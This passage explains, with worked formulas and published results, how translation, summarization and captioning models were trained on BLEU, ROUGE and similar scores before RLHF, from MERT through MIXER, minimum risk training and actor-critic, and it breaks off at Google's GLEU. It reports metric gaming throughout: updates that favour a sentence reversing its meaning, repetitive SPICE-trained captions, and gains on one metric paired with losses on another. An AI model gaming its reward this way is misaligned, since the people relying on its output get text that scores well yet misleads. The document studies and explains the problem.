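# Reinforcement learning on text before RLHF: optimizing BLEU, ROUGE and user ratings

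## How text systems were trained and scored, and what reinforcement learning offered

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a program tries out actions, receives a score for them, and shifts towards the actions that scored higher. In text generation the actions are words, and the score is usually for a finished sentence, summary or reply. Between 2015 and about 2020, several research groups trained translation systems, news summarizers and chatbots this way. Some used BLEU or ROUGE scores, which are computed automatically by comparing a system's output with a text written by a person. Others used star ratings, search clicks or the reactions of people chatting with a bot. This was before reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs, became a standard way to train language models.

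Two problems recur in these experiments. A system can raise its score without writing better text, which is called metric gaming, and the feedback can be too limited or noisy for the system to learn much from it. Both problems stem from how researchers trained and scored text systems before they used reinforcement learning.

### Predicting the next word

A neural text model takes an input, such as a French sentence or a news article, together with the words it has written so far, and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Supervised training shows the model human-written text and raises the probability of each next word in it. Gârbacea and Mei (2020), in *Neural Language Generation*, give the usual objective, which for an input $x$ and a human-written text $y_1,\dots,y_T$ is to minimize

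$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},\,x)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The human-written translation or summary that serves as the target is the reference. If the model gives the three words of a short reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the whole reference has probability 0.1 and the loss is $-\ln 0.1$, about 2.3. The method also goes by the names maximum likelihood and cross-entropy training. It has a great practical advantage: every word of every reference yields a signal, and ordinary calculus tells the computer which way to move each parameter.

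During this training, the model always continues a prefix that a person wrote. In use, it must continue its own words, some of them wrong. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) called this mismatch exposure bias in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, the Facebook paper that brought reinforcement learning on BLEU and ROUGE to neural text models. One odd word early in a sentence produces prefixes unlike any in the model's training data, so its next predictions get worse and the errors accumulate.

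A method called Data as Demonstrator tries to fix this by mixing some of the model's own words into the training prefixes. But it still takes its target words from the reference, position by position, and these don't fit once the model's sentence has diverged from the reference. Ranzato and colleagues give an example in which the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has so far produced "I took a walk". The fifth word of the reference is "walk", so the method trains the model to write "walk" a second time.

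Supervised training also optimizes a different quantity from the one researchers report. Its loss depends only on the probability the model gives the reference word at each position, so the loss is the same whether the remaining probability goes to synonyms or to nonsense. Researchers evaluate complete outputs, and in translation they overwhelmingly used BLEU. Benjamin Marie, Atsushi Fujita and Raphael Rubino reviewed 769 translation papers from 2010 to 2020; 98.8% reported BLEU and 74.3% used BLEU alone, according to the trade outlet Slator.

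### BLEU and ROUGE

Both scores count n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words. BLEU, published in 2002, starts from precision: of all the n-grams in the system's output, what share also occurs in a reference? The count has a ceiling. An n-gram earns credit at most as many times as it occurs in a single reference, so that an output reading "the the the the" gets one match out of four if the reference contains "the" once. Researchers call this clipped precision, $p_n$. BLEU takes it for runs of one, two, three and four words, combines the four numbers in a geometric mean, and multiplies by a brevity penalty BP:

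$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP}\cdot (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r\\ e^{\,1-r/c} & \text{if } c \le r\end{cases}$$

Here $c$ is the length of the output and $r$ is the length of the reference, or of the reference closest in length if there are several. Without the penalty, an output of a few words likely to match the reference would score very well. Standard BLEU scores a whole test set, adding up matches and lengths over all sentences before dividing. Scores run from 0 to 1, but papers usually multiply them by 100, so a "BLEU point" is 0.01 on the original scale.

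ROUGE, the counterpart for summaries, leans towards recall, the share of the reference that the output covers. In the definition by Lin, in *ROUGE*, a software package for scoring summaries, the score for n-grams with one reference is

$$\text{ROUGE-}n = \frac{\text{n-grams of the reference that the output matches}}{\text{all n-grams of the reference}}$$

ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts word pairs. ROUGE-L drops the fixed length and looks for the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, gaps allowed. For a reference of $m$ words and an output of $n$ words,

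$$R = \frac{\text{LCS}}{m}, \qquad P = \frac{\text{LCS}}{n}, \qquad F = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,R\,P}{R+\beta^2 P}$$

and $\beta$ sets how much recall $R$ counts against precision $P$. The balanced version, $\beta = 1$, goes by the name F1. In the summarization contests for which Lin built the package, $\beta$ was so large that only recall mattered. A pure recall score has no defence against length, since adding words can only help, and so it makes sense only where something else holds the summaries short.

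If the reference is "the committee will meet again on friday morning" and the output is "the committee will meet on friday", the reference contains all 6 of the output's words, 4 of its 5 word pairs, 2 of its 4 triples and 1 of its 3 four-word sequences. The geometric mean of these fractions is $(1 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.333)^{1/4} = 0.60$. Because the output is two words short, BLEU multiplies this by $e^{1-8/6} = 0.72$, which gives 0.43. ROUGE-1 is 6/8, ROUGE-2 is 4/7, and ROUGE-L has recall 6/8, precision 1 and F1 of 0.86.

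Now take two other outputs for the same reference, one with the opposite meaning and one a fair paraphrase:

| Output | BLEU | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the committee will meet on friday | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| the committee will not meet again on friday morning | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| the panel reconvenes friday morning | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.46 |

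The sentence that denies the meeting scores highest on every measure. The paraphrase gets a BLEU score of zero because it shares no three-word sequence with the reference, and BLEU uses a geometric mean, which is zero if any of its terms is zero.

Lin had already given an example of this kind. Against the reference "police killed the gunman", the outputs "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" tie on ROUGE-2 because each shares one word pair with the reference. ROUGE-L scores the first 0.75 and the second 0.5 because it accounts for word order across the whole sentence.

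Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006) made the best-known critique of BLEU in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*. They took a real machine translation about a prisoner's flight to Miami, 18 words and punctuation marks long, and cut it wherever two neighbouring words formed a pair found in none of the four references. Shuffling the resulting eight pieces breaks no match, so all 8! = 40,320 orderings score at least as well as the original, including one that opens "which will he was". Two words in the output, "when" and "taken", matched nothing, so "black" and "helicopters" could replace them without lowering the score.

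Callison-Burch and colleagues also found problems with BLEU scores for real systems, in the 2005 evaluation run by NIST, the American standards agency. The Arabic-English entry that human judges ranked first came sixth on BLEU. In one sentence it wrote "will not attend" where the reference had "would boycott", and got no credit for the phrase. Judges gave that sentence 4s and 5s out of 5, but they gave 2s and 3s to a rival output with about as many matching n-grams. Across all seven entries, BLEU accounted for 14% of the variation in judges' ratings of how much meaning the systems had kept.

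In the odd entry, English speakers had chosen among machine-made phrases and edited the result, so it was not fully automatic. Without it, the 14% rises to 87%. The other six entries were statistical systems of the same type, trained on the same data, and BLEU worked quite well among them. The evidence therefore supports using BLEU to compare similar systems. It gives much less support for training on the score, because training can produce a system unlike the ones on which the correlation held.

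### Tuning a handful of weights

People trained translation systems to score well on BLEU long before neural translation. The statistical systems of the 2000s assembled a translation from phrases and ranked the candidates by a weighted sum of features. *Optimization for Statistical Machine Translation* (Neubig and Watanabe, 2016) lists typical features, such as the probabilities of the phrase translations, a language model's estimate of fluency, and a word penalty that measures length. The phrase tables came from hundreds of thousands to tens of millions of sentence pairs, and the weights came from a separate set of about a thousand.

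Setting the weights by BLEU is difficult because BLEU has no useful gradient. Suppose a system has two candidate translations of a sentence and one adjustable weight $\lambda$. Candidate A scores $2+\lambda$ and candidate B scores $1+3\lambda$, so the system outputs A when $\lambda$ is below 0.5 and B when it is above. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.2 to 0.3 changes the candidates' scores but not the output, so BLEU stays the same. At 0.5 the output switches and BLEU jumps. The slope is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so the gradient-based methods used in supervised training don't work. A neural model that picks its most probable word at each step has the same problem.

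Och (2003), in *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation* (MERT), avoided this problem by not using the slope. With all other weights fixed, each candidate's score is a straight line in $\lambda$, as above, and MERT finds the points where the top line changes. *Minimum Error Rate Training and the Convex Hull Semiring* (2013) explains that the error is constant between those points, so adding up the errors for all tuning sentences gives a step function for the whole set. MERT picks the interval where this function is lowest. *Scalable Machine Translation in Memory Constrained Environments* (2016) suggests the middle of the interval as the robust choice. MERT then moves on to the next weight. After a round of this, the system translates the tuning set again with its new weights, adds the new candidates to its lists, and repeats the process.

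MERT became the standard method, but its original form could handle only a few weights. Its successors could handle thousands, though one of them, pairwise ranking optimization (PRO), ran into problems. PRO takes pairs of candidate translations of the same sentence and trains the system to prefer the one with the higher BLEU. This requires scoring single sentences, for which BLEU is often zero, as with the committee paraphrase. The usual workaround, BLEU+1, adds one to both the matches and the total for every n-gram length, which raises the paraphrase's score from zero to 0.21.

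Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel (2012), in *Optimizing for Sentence-Level BLEU+1 Yields Short Translations*, investigated why systems tuned with PRO produced translations that were too short. They measured the length of the output relative to the references on the tuning data, for Arabic-English news and talks. The ratio was between 0.952 and 0.986 when the target was sentence-level BLEU+1, and between 0.997 and 1.006 when it was BLEU computed over many sentences. The problem came mostly from the sentence-level score rather than from PRO. With the corpus-level score, PRO had a ratio of 1.000 on all three set-ups, while MIRA, a rival algorithm that normally doesn't have this problem, also produced short translations when given the sentence-level score.

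Part of the cause is a flaw in the patch. It adds one to the matches, as if the reference had an extra matching word, but still uses the old reference length for the brevity penalty. Precision therefore rises while the penalty for being short does not. In the committee example, the patch raises the six-word output's score by 17% and the nine-word output's by 10%. The other part of the cause is that sentences are scored one at a time. Corpus-level BLEU lets a long sentence make up for a short one elsewhere, but a sentence scored alone gains nothing from being longer than its reference.

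Adding the missing word to the reference length fixed much of the problem. In the worst case, the length ratio rose from 0.952 to 0.991, and BLEU on fresh test data rose by 0.65 points. Nakov and colleagues claim the shortening only for the tuning data, because test sentences can differ in how wordy their references are. These systems had few weights to adjust and chose among candidates already filtered by a phrase table and a language model, yet a small imbalance in the tuning target still affected their output. On the talks used for tuning, PRO beat MERT on average single-sentence BLEU but lost on corpus BLEU, the measure the field cared about. Like PRO, reinforcement learning scores each output separately.

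### The policy gradient

A neural translation model has far too many parameters for a search along one line after another. What reinforcement learning offers instead is a change of target. The model becomes a policy, a decision-maker that picks one word at a time by drawing from its own probabilities. The score of the finished text becomes the reward $r(y)$. Training then raises the expected reward, the average over everything the policy might write:

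$$J(\theta) = \sum_{y} p_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(y)$$

The BLEU of any single output still changes in jumps, but the output probabilities change smoothly with $\theta$, so the average BLEU does too. Statistical translation had used a similar method called risk minimization, which Neubig and Watanabe cover in their survey.

The gradient takes three lines. The reward of a given output does not depend on $\theta$, so only the probability needs differentiating, and since $\nabla \log p = \nabla p / p$, one can write $\nabla p$ as $p\,\nabla \log p$:

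$$\begin{aligned}\nabla J &= \sum_{y} r(y)\,\nabla p_\theta(y \mid x)\\ &= \sum_{y} p_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(y)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\\ &= \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[\,r(y)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big]\end{aligned}$$

The last line is an average over the policy's own outputs, so a sample can estimate it. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, draws an output, scores it, and moves the parameters to make that output more likely, in proportion to its reward. This works without differentiating the reward or knowing how it was produced, so the reward can be BLEU or a number that a reader typed in.

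BLEU is never negative, so plain REINFORCE raises the probability of every output it samples, good or bad, and raises it more for better outputs. Subtracting a baseline reward $b$, an estimate of the policy's average reward, makes training lower the probability of below-average outputs instead, which matters a great deal in practice. The expected gradient stays the same because the probabilities add up to one: $\sum_y b\,\nabla p_\theta(y \mid x) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0$.

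The committee sentences can serve once more. Imagine a policy that can write only the three outputs in the table, with probabilities of 50% for the short one, 30% for the one with "not", and 20% for the paraphrase. It holds one adjustable number per output and turns the three into probabilities with the usual softmax function. Training draws the first two. Their rewards are 0.43 and 0.60, and the baseline reward is 0.50, so the short sentence has an advantage of −0.07 and the one with "not" an advantage of +0.10. For a softmax, the gradient of the log-probability is 1 minus the probability for the output drawn, and minus the probability for each of the others. Adding up the two contributions gives:

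- short sentence: $-0.07 \times 0.5 + 0.10 \times (-0.5) = -0.085$
- sentence with "not": $-0.07 \times (-0.3) + 0.10 \times 0.7 = +0.091$
- paraphrase: $-0.07 \times (-0.2) + 0.10 \times (-0.2) = -0.006$

After a step of size 1, the probabilities are about 47%, 33% and 20%. The sentence that gets the facts backwards has become more likely and the correct one less likely. The update still raised the policy's expected BLEU, as the algorithm is meant to do, so this is a small example of metric gaming.

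Without the baseline reward, the same two draws would have given 45%, 39% and 16%. The paraphrase would have lost a fifth of its probability merely because it was not drawn. Such changes cancel out over many draws but add noise when there are only a few, and the baseline reward removes most of that noise.

Policy gradients address both problems with supervised training. The model trains on prefixes it generated itself, which deals with exposure bias, and it optimizes the score the researcher intends to report. The difficulty is that the search space is very large. Ranzato and colleagues put the vocabulary at 10,000 words or more and sentences at 10 to 30 words, and even the lowest of those figures allow $10^{40}$ different outputs. A policy that started from random parameters would produce gibberish, score about zero every time, and have nothing to learn from, so Ranzato and colleagues started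 from a model that had already had supervised training.

### Bandit feedback and three kinds of sparseness

Bandit feedback is feedback on only the output that the system showed, without information about the alternatives or the right answer. For example, a user might give a translation two stars without supplying a better one. The term comes from "one-armed bandits", or slot machines, because a gambler who pulls one lever in a row of machines learns what that machine pays but nothing about the others.

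Training on BLEU only resembles this situation. The algorithm uses the scores of the outputs it sampled, but because the reference translation is stored, the computer can score a thousand more outputs for the same sentence with very little computation. Real users see only one translation of a sentence. If a company keeps only a log of what it showed and how people reacted, it can't find out how they would have reacted to a different translation.

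Papers on learning from feedback often call the feedback sparse, but the word can have quite different meanings. One meaning is that a whole text gets a single score. The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words, so the same factor $r-b$ multiplies every word's contribution. In the worked update, "not" got the same credit as "committee", though it alone ruined the sentence. Supervised training provides a target word at every position. Scores or error marks for single words would reduce this kind of sparseness.

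"Sparse" can also mean that only one of many possible outputs gets a score. Marking individual words does little about that, because the scores of untried outputs remain unknown. Sampling more outputs helps if an automatic metric scores them, but with human judges it multiplies the work. One alternative is a reward estimator, a model that learns from past feedback to predict the score of an untried output, although its errors then become part of the reward.

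Feedback can also be sparse because most users never rate anything. A website can show a translation to many readers and hear from hardly any of them, and those few may not be typical of the rest. Word-level marks and extra samples can't replace the missing ratings. The alternative is implicit feedback, which is inferred from what people do anyway, such as clicking on a search result or answering a chatbot in a friendly tone. It is far more plentiful than star ratings, but people click for many reasons besides the quality of the text.

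## MIXER: Facebook trains on BLEU and ROUGE directly (2015)

Ranzato and colleagues could have a computer score as many outputs as they liked, but plain REINFORCE still failed when they started it from random parameters. They tried it on summarization, translation and image captioning, and it never converged in a reasonable time. They then succeeded with a method they named MIXER, for Mixed Incremental Cross-Entropy Reinforce. It starts from a supervised model and switches training to reinforcement learning a few words at a time, beginning at the end of the sentence.

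### Why a random start fails

A network with random parameters gives every word roughly the same probability. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, it would write a particular pair of words in a particular place once in 100 million tries. If the output and the reference are both ten-word headlines, each has nine word pairs, and only about one sampled headline in 1.2 million would contain any pair from the reference. The others would all get a ROUGE-2 score of zero, giving REINFORCE no differences in score to learn from.

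Supervised training narrows the search, which Ranzato and colleagues describe using perplexity, roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step. A random model has a perplexity close to the size of the vocabulary, about 10,000, while a good model trained on one of their datasets had a perplexity of 50. The chance of sampling a particular word pair therefore rises from roughly one in 100 million to one in 2,500. Samples then differ in score often enough for REINFORCE to distinguish better ones from worse ones.

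### From the last words to the first

MIXER begins with 20 passes through the data using ordinary supervised training, or 25 for translation. It then splits every training text in two. For the first 13 words of a 15-word headline, the longest the summarizer handled, the model still learns to predict each reference word from the human-written words before it. It draws the last two words from its own probabilities, and REINFORCE adjusts those probabilities using the ROUGE score of the finished headline. After five passes, REINFORCE trains the last four words, then the last six, and after seven or eight such stages it trains the whole headline. The captioning model also added two words per stage, and the translation model added three.

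Each stage therefore has a mixed loss, with supervised training on the start of the text and the reward on the end. The schedule also makes it easier to tell which words affected the score, since the whole text gets only one. When the model chooses only the last two words, any difference in score between two samples must come from those words.

The two halves of the loss have nearly the same gradient. At position $t$ the network computes a number for every word in the vocabulary, and the softmax turns this list $o_t$ into the probabilities $p_t$. If $\mathbf{1}(w)$ is a list with a 1 for word $w$ and 0 everywhere else, then

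$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial o_t} = p_t - \mathbf{1}(w_t) \quad\text{(supervised)}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial o_t} = (r - b_t)\,\big(p_t - \mathbf{1}(\hat w_t)\big) \quad\text{(REINFORCE)}$$

where $w_t$ is the reference word and $\hat w_t$ the word the model drew. REINFORCE treats the model's own word as if it were the reference word, with a strength that depends on the reward. If a headline scores 0.30 and the baseline reward is 0.20, the model moves towards the word it drew at a tenth of the usual strength. If the headline scores 0.10, the model moves away from the word by the same amount.

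The baseline reward $b_t$ comes from a small linear model that predicts the final score from the network's internal state at each position. It trains alongside the main network to minimize the squared difference between its prediction and the actual reward. The prediction changes as the sentence grows, so a word late in a promising sentence needs a higher final score to be reinforced than the same word in a poor one. Ranzato and colleagues kept the prediction error from altering the main network, to avoid a feedback loop, and warned that poor predictions slow learning. A later variant, self-critical training, instead uses the score of the main network's most probable output as the baseline reward.

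### Higher scores on three tasks

The summarization model generated a headline from the first sentence of a news article. The translation data came from subtitles of TED talks, and the captioning data from MSCOCO, a collection of photographs with five human-written captions each. The models were small by later standards, with 128 hidden units for summarization, 256 for translation and 512 for captioning. MIXER was compared with Data as Demonstrator, which mixes the model's own words into the training prefixes, among other methods.

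| Task | Training data | Score | Supervised | Data as Demonstrator | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | 179,414 sentences with headlines | ROUGE-2 | 13.01 | 12.18 | 16.22 |
| German-English translation | about 153,000 sentence pairs | BLEU | 17.74 | 20.12 | 20.73 |
| Image captioning | about 80,000 images | BLEU | 27.8 | 28.16 | 29.16 |

The test sets held 22,259 headlines, 6,750 sentences and 5,000 images. MIXER did best on all three, but it trains the model both on its own prefixes and on the metric. Data as Demonstrator changes only the prefixes, yet it improved translation by 2.4 BLEU points, compared with MIXER's 3.0. Most of MIXER's gain in translation may therefore have little to do with the reward. In summarization, Data as Demonstrator did worse than supervised training, so the case for the reward is stronger there.

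These scores come from greedy generation, in which the model writes its most probable word at each step. Deployed systems mostly used beam search, which keeps the $k$ most probable partial sentences at every step. This avoids some dead ends but takes about $k$ times as much computation. On two of the three tasks, greedy MIXER scored higher than every other method with beam search. It was also at least ten times faster than the supervised model with a beam of ten. Beam search improved MIXER's scores too, but in translation it helped the supervised model more. In *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction*, Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues (2016) estimated the translation scores with beam search from the Facebook paper's plot. Their estimates were at most 20.3 for supervised training and 21.9 for MIXER, which would reduce MIXER's advantage from 3.0 points to about 1.6.

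Better supervised models soon outscored both. On the same translation task, *From Credit Assignment to Entropy Regularization* (Dai, Xie and Hovy, 2018) reports an average of 28.06 BLEU over nine runs of supervised training alone, more than seven points above MIXER.

### Better on the trained metric, worse on another

Ranzato and colleagues also trained a summarizer on BLEU and scored each version on both metrics:

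| Summarizer | ROUGE-2 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 13.01 | 8.16 |
| MIXER trained on ROUGE-2 | 16.22 | 5.80 |
| MIXER trained on BLEU | 15.1 | 9.32 |

Training on ROUGE raised the headlines' ROUGE score by a quarter and lowered their BLEU score by more than a quarter. Ranzato and colleagues took this as evidence that it is important to optimize the metric used at test time. It is also an early warning of metric gaming, because the two metrics are meant to measure much the same thing, and both scores should have risen if the headlines had simply improved.

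One possible reason is that the ROUGE-2 reward measured only recall, which never penalizes extra words, whereas BLEU does. The average reference headline had about 10 words and the model could write up to 15, which left room for padding. The paper doesn't give the lengths of the outputs, so this is a guess. But it fits the results of the summarizer trained on BLEU, which improved on both metrics and got about two-thirds of the ROUGE gain that came from training on ROUGE.

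One of the nine sample headlines in the paper gets its story wrong. The article's first sentence says that Greece risks bankruptcy "if it does not take radical extra measures to fix its finances". MIXER's headline was "greece does not take radical measures to", then a placeholder for a rare word, then "deficit". Dropping the "if" turned a warning into a report that Greece was doing nothing. The reference was "greece risks bankruptcy without radical action", which shares no word pair with MIXER's headline, so the headline's ROUGE-2 score is zero. The headlines from the three other methods also score zero, as would a correct headline in different words, so a reward like this can't teach a model to keep the "if".

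MIXER does better on other samples. In one story, an American envoy told Australia's opposition that Washington had made no decision on attacking Iraq. The supervised model wrote that the opposition party was making "progress on military action", while MIXER attributed the statement to the envoy and kept the "no decision".

Nine samples are too few to show how often either happened, and the paper reports no human evaluation. Nobody knows whether readers would have preferred the MIXER headlines, whether those headlines contained more false statements than the supervised ones, or whether the writing got worse when BLEU dropped to 5.80.

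The closest evidence on whether people prefer MIXER's output comes from image captions. In *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2016) reimplemented MIXER and reproduced its BLEU result, then built their own policy-gradient method. They also had people rate captions for 492 images. Raters found 38% of the supervised model's captions at least "okay", and gave significantly better ratings to a model trained on a blend of BLEU, ROUGE and two other metrics. This suggests that training on automatic scores can produce text that people like better, although the raters never saw MIXER's captions.

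Liu and colleagues also found a clear case of metric gaming. SPICE, a metric that checks whether a caption names the same objects and relations as the references, agreed with human ratings better than any other metric then available. But when they trained a model on SPICE alone, its caption for a photograph of a fire engine included "with a bus on the street with a bus on the street". They concluded that a metric used for training must give high scores to captions that people consider good and must not give high scores to bad ones. SPICE met only the first condition. Adding CIDEr, a metric based on n-grams, fixed the repetition. People rated the resulting captions 4 percentage points higher than those from the model trained on the blend, even though that model had scored higher on every standard metric.

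### Minimum risk training: comparing a hundred translations

MIXER samples one output per training sentence, so each update is noisy. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, brought over a technique from statistical translation that samples many. The risk is the expected loss, and if the loss is minus the sentence's BLEU score, minimizing the risk is the same as maximizing the expected reward. Only the estimate differs. For each source sentence, the method draws up to 100 translations, removes duplicates, adds the reference, and minimizes

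$$\tilde{\mathcal R}(\theta) = -\sum_{y \in S} w(y)\, r(y), \qquad w(y) = \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y' \in S} p_\theta(y' \mid x)^{\alpha}}$$

where $S$ is the set of candidates and the weights $w$ add up to one. Differentiating gives

$$\nabla \tilde{\mathcal R} = -\alpha \sum_{y \in S} w(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x), \qquad \bar r = \sum_{y \in S} w(y)\, r(y)$$

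The method uses the candidates' average score, $\bar r$, as the baseline reward, so it doesn't need a separate model to predict the baseline. Edunov, Ott and colleagues (2017) point out in *Classical Structured Prediction Losses for Sequence to Sequence Learning* that this average is the same for every word of the sentence, whereas MIXER's prediction changes from word to word.

The exponent $\alpha$ was critical. Shen and colleagues got their best results at 0.005, where a translation a thousand times as probable as another gets only 3.5% more weight, so the candidates count almost equally. The three committee sentences and their reference have BLEU scores of 0.43, 0.60, 0 and 1, which average 0.51 under this weighting. Training strongly raises the probability of the reference, slightly raises that of the sentence with the wrong "not", slightly lowers that of the short correct one, and strongly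 lowers that of the paraphrase. More samples make the comparison steadier but don't change how BLEU ranks the sentences.

The method beat supervised training by up to 7.20 BLEU points on Chinese-English, from 33.73 to 40.93 on one test set, with 2.56 million training pairs. English-French rose from 29.88 to 31.30 and English-German from 16.45 to 18.02. Shen and colleagues suggest that the Chinese-English gains were larger because those test sets had four references per sentence and Chinese and English are less closely related than the other pairs.

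Shen and colleagues also varied the metric they trained on. Training on BLEU improved all three metrics they tried on the Chinese-English validation data. Training on TER, which counts the edits needed to turn the output into the reference, improved TER but lowered the score on NIST, a relative of BLEU, from 8.26 to 6.02. The model trained on BLEU had the best TER, better even than the model trained on TER. They attributed this to scoring single sentences in training but whole test sets in evaluation.

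Unlike the Facebook paper, this one includes a human comparison. Two evaluators compared two translations of each of 100 Chinese sentences without knowing which system had produced them. One preferred minimum risk training for 54 sentences and supervised training for 22, and the other preferred them for 53 and 25. The sample is small and comes from the language pair with the largest BLEU gains, but the two evaluators agreed closely. The comparison is good evidence that a large rise in BLEU can mean better translations.

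### Actor-critic: a value for every word

Bahdanau and colleagues, at the Université de Montréal, went after the problem of having one score for a whole sentence. They trained two networks. The actor is the translation model, and the critic estimates how much each possible next word is worth. The value of a word $a$ after the words $\hat y_{<t}$ is the reward still to come if the actor writes $a$ and then finishes the sentence in its usual way:

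$$Q(a;\hat y_{<t}) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T \,\big|\, \hat y_t = a\,\big]$$

The actor's gradient then uses a separate value for every word in the vocabulary at every position:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{\hat y \sim p_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{a} \nabla p_\theta(a \mid \hat y_{<t}, x)\; Q(a;\hat y_{<t})\right]$$

At each position, REINFORCE learns only about the word it sampled, whereas the critic here also estimates the value of each word the actor could have chosen instead. The critic uses the reference translation to make these estimates, which is possible because the critic is needed only during training.

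A model normally receives its BLEU score only at the end of a sentence, so Bahdanau and colleagues divided the score among the words. They scored every partial translation and rewarded each word with the change it caused, $r_t = R(\hat y_1,\dots,\hat y_t) - R(\hat y_1,\dots,\hat y_{t-1})$. If a word raises the score from 0.20 to 0.26, its reward is 0.06, and the rewards still add up to the score of the full sentence. The critic also learns from each word. Its target is the word's reward plus the average value of the possible next words, as estimated by a slowly updated copy of the critic.

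In one example, the reference translation of a German sentence is "and there's one I want to talk about", and the actor produced "tell you about" instead of "talk about". At that position the critic gave "talk" a value of 3.7 and the next-highest word, "you", a value of 2.4. This signal is far more precise than a single score for the sentence. But "tell you about" is also a good translation, and the critic gives it a lower value because the reward is still BLEU against one reference.

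On MIXER's translation data, with a similar model, the BLEU scores were:

| Training | Greedy | Beam search |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 19.33 | 21.46 |
| REINFORCE with a linear baseline reward | 20.92 | 21.35 |
| REINFORCE with the critic as baseline reward | 22.24 | 22.58 |
| Actor-critic | 21.66 | 22.45 |

The full method gained 2.3 points with greedy generation and 1.0 with beam search. On English-French, with 12 million sentence pairs and some supervised training mixed in, the gains were 1.5 and 0.4. In a separate test, awarding the whole score at the end instead of breaking it up lowered the result by only about half a point. Without the critic's step-by-step learning, the score fell from 23.2 to 16.4.

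REINFORCE with the critic did best on the small dataset, even though its gradient is noisier. Bahdanau and colleagues noticed that training on sampled outputs slowed progress on the training data but improved results on new sentences, as if the samples were extra training data. This raised doubt about whether such gains come from the reward at all, a question later researchers pursued. The paper has no human evaluation.

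### How much depends on the supervised start

Both networks in the actor-critic method need pretraining. A random actor gets almost no reward, which leaves the critic little to learn from, and a random critic provides no useful training signal for the actor. Bahdanau and colleagues therefore gave the actor supervised training first, then trained the critic on the actor's outputs while keeping the actor fixed. They didn't use MIXER's gradual schedule, and their REINFORCE with a linear baseline still matched MIXER's score, though it started from a stronger supervised model. Liu and colleagues found the schedule fragile and needed ten attempts with different settings to get MIXER's best result on captions. The supervised start thus seems to matter more than the gradual schedule.

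Shen and colleagues mention that minimum risk training can start from random parameters, but takes much longer. It probably helps that their candidate set always includes the reference, so at least one candidate has a high score. But Edunov and colleagues found that including the reference can destabilize training, because the model can learn to give nearly everything a low probability as long as the reference's is slightly higher. They left the reference out and started from supervised models.

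Ding and Soricut (2017), in *Cold-Start Reinforcement Learning with Softmax Policy Gradient*, aimed to remove the supervised start. A simple policy gradient without a baseline reward failed for them too, and didn't improve even a model that had already had supervised training. Their alternative draws training sentences from a distribution proportional to $p_\theta(y \mid x)\,e^{r(y)}$, which favours outputs that are both probable and well scored. In practice, it builds each sentence word by word. At some positions it follows the model, and at others it picks the word that raises the ROUGE score most. From a random start, this method reached a ROUGE-L score of 37.8 on news headlines, compared with 35.2 for supervised training.

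The method needs the reference to find the best next word. If it follows the score at every position, it reproduces the reference and becomes supervised training. So it removes the separate first phase but, like the critic, still relies on human-written answers. Star ratings come without such answers, so a system that learns from them has to start with a model that already writes well enough to get some good ratings.

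## Google Translate: higher BLEU without better human ratings (2016)

Google tried reinforcement learning on a system built for Google Translate and, unlike the Facebook and Montréal groups, asked people to judge the translations. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) describes a network with eight layers for reading the source sentence and eight for writing the translation. A final stage of reinforcement learning raised its English–French BLEU score by almost a point, but bilingual raters saw no improvement.

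### A reward for single sentences

Because BLEU behaves badly on single sentences, even with the usual patch, Wu and colleagues used a score of their own, GLEU. It puts all runs of one to four words into a single pool and counts how many the output shares with the reference. Dividing the matches $M$ by the number of n-grams in the output gives precision, dividing by the number in the reference gives recall, and GLEU is the smaller of the two:

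$$\text{GLEU} = \min\left(\frac{M}{N_{\text{output}}},\ \frac{M}{N_{\text{reference}}}\right)$$

The reference "the committee will meet again on friday morning" has 8 + 7 + 6 + 5 = 26 n-grams. The output "the committee will meet on friday" has 18, of which 6 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 13 match. Its precision is 13/18, or 0.72, its recall is 13/26, or 0.50, and its GLEU is therefore 0.50. The other two committee sentences work out as follows:

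| Output | N-grams | Matches | Precision | Recall | GLEU | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the committee will meet on friday | 18 | 13 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| the committee will not meet again on friday morning | 30 | 20 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| the panel reconvenes friday morning | 14 | 4 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.00 |

The paraphrase now gets some credit because GLEU adds up the matches instead of multiplying four fractions. GLEU also needs no brevity penalty, because leaving words out lowers recall and padding lowers precision. It corrects how BLEU scores short texts, but like BLEU it doesn't measure meaning, so the sentence with the wrong "not" still scores highest. Wu and colleagues chose GLEU partly because it correlated well with BLEU over a whole test set.

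### Three more days of training

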